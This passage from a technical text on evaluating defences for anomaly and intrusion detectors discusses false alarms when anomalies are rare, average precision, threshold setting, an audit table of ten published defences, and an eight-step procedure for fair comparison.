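The attack on the baseline needs as much care as the attack on the defence, because a weak attack on either one distorts the comparison, and a weak attack on the baseline makes the defence look less useful than it is. On Fashion-MNIST, undefended Deep SVDD scored 7.9% under PGD but 48.1% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed many harmful changes that PGD found. PrincipaLS's advantage over Deep SVDD would therefore be 61.3 points under PGD but only 19.4 under AutoAttack. Using each detector's lowest result, it would be 59.6 points.

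### False alarms when anomalies are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose a network carries a million flows (separate connections) a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious flows and flags 1% of harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. The same detector has very different precision depending on how common anomalies are:

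| Share of anomalies | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the image tests by Lo and colleagues | 98.9% |
| 0.4% | 26.5% |
| 0.01%, as in the network example | 0.9% |

For half of the alarms in the network example to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless flows. Its AUROC would give little indication of whether it meets this standard. For example, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate could have any AUROC between 0.891 and 0.999.

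Other common measures hide the problem too. In the network example, accuracy is 99.0%, and balanced accuracy, which averages the detector's accuracy on malicious and on harmless flows, is 94.5%. Alatawi combines balanced accuracy, macro F1 and the share of altered intrusions that pass as normal into a Robustness Index, on which the defended ensemble scores 0.98. Such an index makes it easy to rank detectors, but an operator cannot work out the number of false alarms from it.

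Average precision is more informative when anomalies are rare. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, use it as their main measure of ranking. They study detectors that analyse provenance, a record of which programs start other programs, open files or use the network. Average precision goes down the list of inputs, from the highest score to the lowest, and adds up

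$$AP=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

$P_n$ is the precision among the first $n$ ranked inputs, and $R_n$ is the share of all anomalies found among them. If a list of 1,000 inputs has two anomalies, in positions 10 and 20, the precision is 1/10 at the first and 2/20 at the second, so the average precision is 0.1. The AUROC is 0.986, because only 27 of the 1,996 anomaly-normal pairs are in the wrong order.

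Guerra and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms at a chosen threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The detector in the network example scores 0.09.

Average precision has to be reported with the share of anomalies in the test set, because random scores give an average precision about equal to that share. The share also determines the lowest possible average precision, which can be used to check published figures. Mirzaei and colleagues report 3.9% under attack on MVTec AD for the undefended detector Transformaly. The test set contains 467 normal and 1,258 defective images, so the worst possible ranking, with every normal image scored above every defective one, would still give an average precision of about 51% over the whole set. If the normal images were counted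 as the ones to find, the minimum would be 15%. The published value must come from a different calculation, so it should not be compared with values from other studies.

The same study reports a more practical measure, the share of normal images that cause false alarms when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. On MVTec AD, COBRA's rate is 18.5% on clean images, despite a clean AUROC of 89.1%, and 36.8% under attack. At these rates, a factory that makes 1,000 good parts a day would have 185 false alarms on clean images and 368 under attack.

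The comparison also depends on what counts as a detection. Guerra and colleagues distinguish between noticing an intrusion, which takes a single alert, and finding all the programs involved. Suppose an attacker disguises ten programs so well that the detector has only a 10% chance of catching each. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one alert is still $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because the attacker would use the same disguise for all ten. An evaluation of a defence should therefore include both measures.

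Very simple detectors are a useful check on the test data. Guerra and colleagues listed the program names and file paths seen in training and flagged anything new. On several datasets, this method matched or beat trained neural networks at a fixed threshold. A good clean result on such data therefore does not show that a detector has learned much about normal behaviour. Guerra and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but the same problem applies to defended detectors.

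### Resetting the threshold

A defence can change the scale of the anomaly scores. For example, a purifier that brings features closer to normal data may lower every score. If the operator then keeps the old threshold, the defended detector raises fewer alarms, both true and false. A comparison at that threshold mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of a stricter alarm rule.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the million flows with 100 malicious ones.

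| Detector | False alarms, clean | Malicious flows caught, clean | Malicious flows caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Defended, old threshold | 2,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Defended, new threshold | 10,000 | 85 | 65 |

With the old threshold, the defended detector seems to miss 30 more malicious flows on clean data than the undefended one, but most of this loss comes from the threshold. When both detectors raise the same number of false alarms, the defended one detects only five fewer malicious flows on clean data and 55 more under attack.

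The operator has to set the threshold before seeing the test data. Guerra and colleagues set it to the highest score among harmless validation data, kept separate from the test period. They also use validation data to choose which version of the network to keep from training. Making either choice with the test data would give the detector information that isn't available before it goes into use.

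Setting the threshold at the highest validation score gives few false alarms, but the number depends on how much validation data there is. If new harmless inputs resemble the validation data, the chance that one scores higher than all $n$ validation inputs is $1/(n+1)$. With 999 validation inputs, this is 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless flows. Two detectors being compared should therefore use the same validation data, or set their thresholds at a fixed percentile of the validation scores, such as the 99th.

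The threshold set on clean data has to stay fixed during the attack. COBRA's false-alarm rate of 36.8% under attack does not meet this condition, because it uses a threshold chosen to catch 95% of attacked anomalies, and choosing that threshold requires labels for them. An operator who kept the threshold from clean data might have a lower false-alarm rate but miss far more than 5% of the anomalies. Studies that report only AUROC do not show how a detector performs at a fixed threshold.

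### An audit of ten comparisons

The table applies these criteria to ten defences. "Same detector" means that the developers also attacked their detector with the defence removed. For adversarially trained networks, an ordinary white-box attack counts as one that takes the defence into account, because the defence has no separate part that the attack could ignore. A dash marks a point that was not assessed.

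| Defence | Undefended baseline | Inputs attacked | Attacker knows the defence | Equal budget | Repeated runs or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS | same detector | normal and anomalous | yes | yes | speed |
| COBRA | same detector | normal and anomalous | yes | yes | five runs, training time, speed |
| PatchShift with FeaturePurifier | same detector | normal and anomalous | yes, but the attack fell short on VisA | not with COBRA | three runs |
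| ZARND | same detector with ordinary features | normal and anomalous | yes | yes | needs no detector training |
| AdvRAD | other detectors | – | yes | yes | one network run per image |
| ARAE | another autoencoder | normal only | – | yes | – |
| LARAR | a wider network | – | yes, but with small PGD steps | yes | – |
| SAGE | same type of network | – | no | yes | time per record |
| AR-NIDS | average of other detectors | intrusions only | no | yes | – |
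| RLD and FPC | none for the complete system | intrusions only | no | no comparison | – |

The image defences come closest to a complete comparison. Of the four defences for network intrusion detectors at the bottom of the table, only LARAR was tested against an attacker with full knowledge.

COBRA does well in every column despite its implausible results on MNIST. A study can follow the right procedure and still use an attack that misses harmful changes. Some columns also matter more than others. If a running time is missing, others can time the code themselves, but they can't calculate the gain from the defence without an undefended result under attack.

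### A procedure for a sound comparison

1. Describe the attacker: which inputs they can alter, by how much, in which distance measure, and what they know about the detector.
2. Train the detector with and without the defence on the same data and network, and try equally many settings of each. Add the best undefended detector available and a very simple one.
3. Set each threshold on clean normal validation data so that both versions have the same false-alarm rate, then leave it unchanged.
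4. Attack both versions with the same budget and similar computing effort. Include an attack designed for the defence, and keep the most harmful result for each input.
5. Repeat the attack at several budgets, including those in earlier studies, until the AUROC falls below 0.5.
6. Repeat the whole experiment at least three times, using the same data split for both versions in each run, and report how much the gain varies.
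7. Report the four AUROC values, together with the share of anomalies caught and the false-alarm rate at the fixed threshold. Convert these rates into alarms per day for a realistic share of anomalies.
8. Report the training time and the time per input for both versions.
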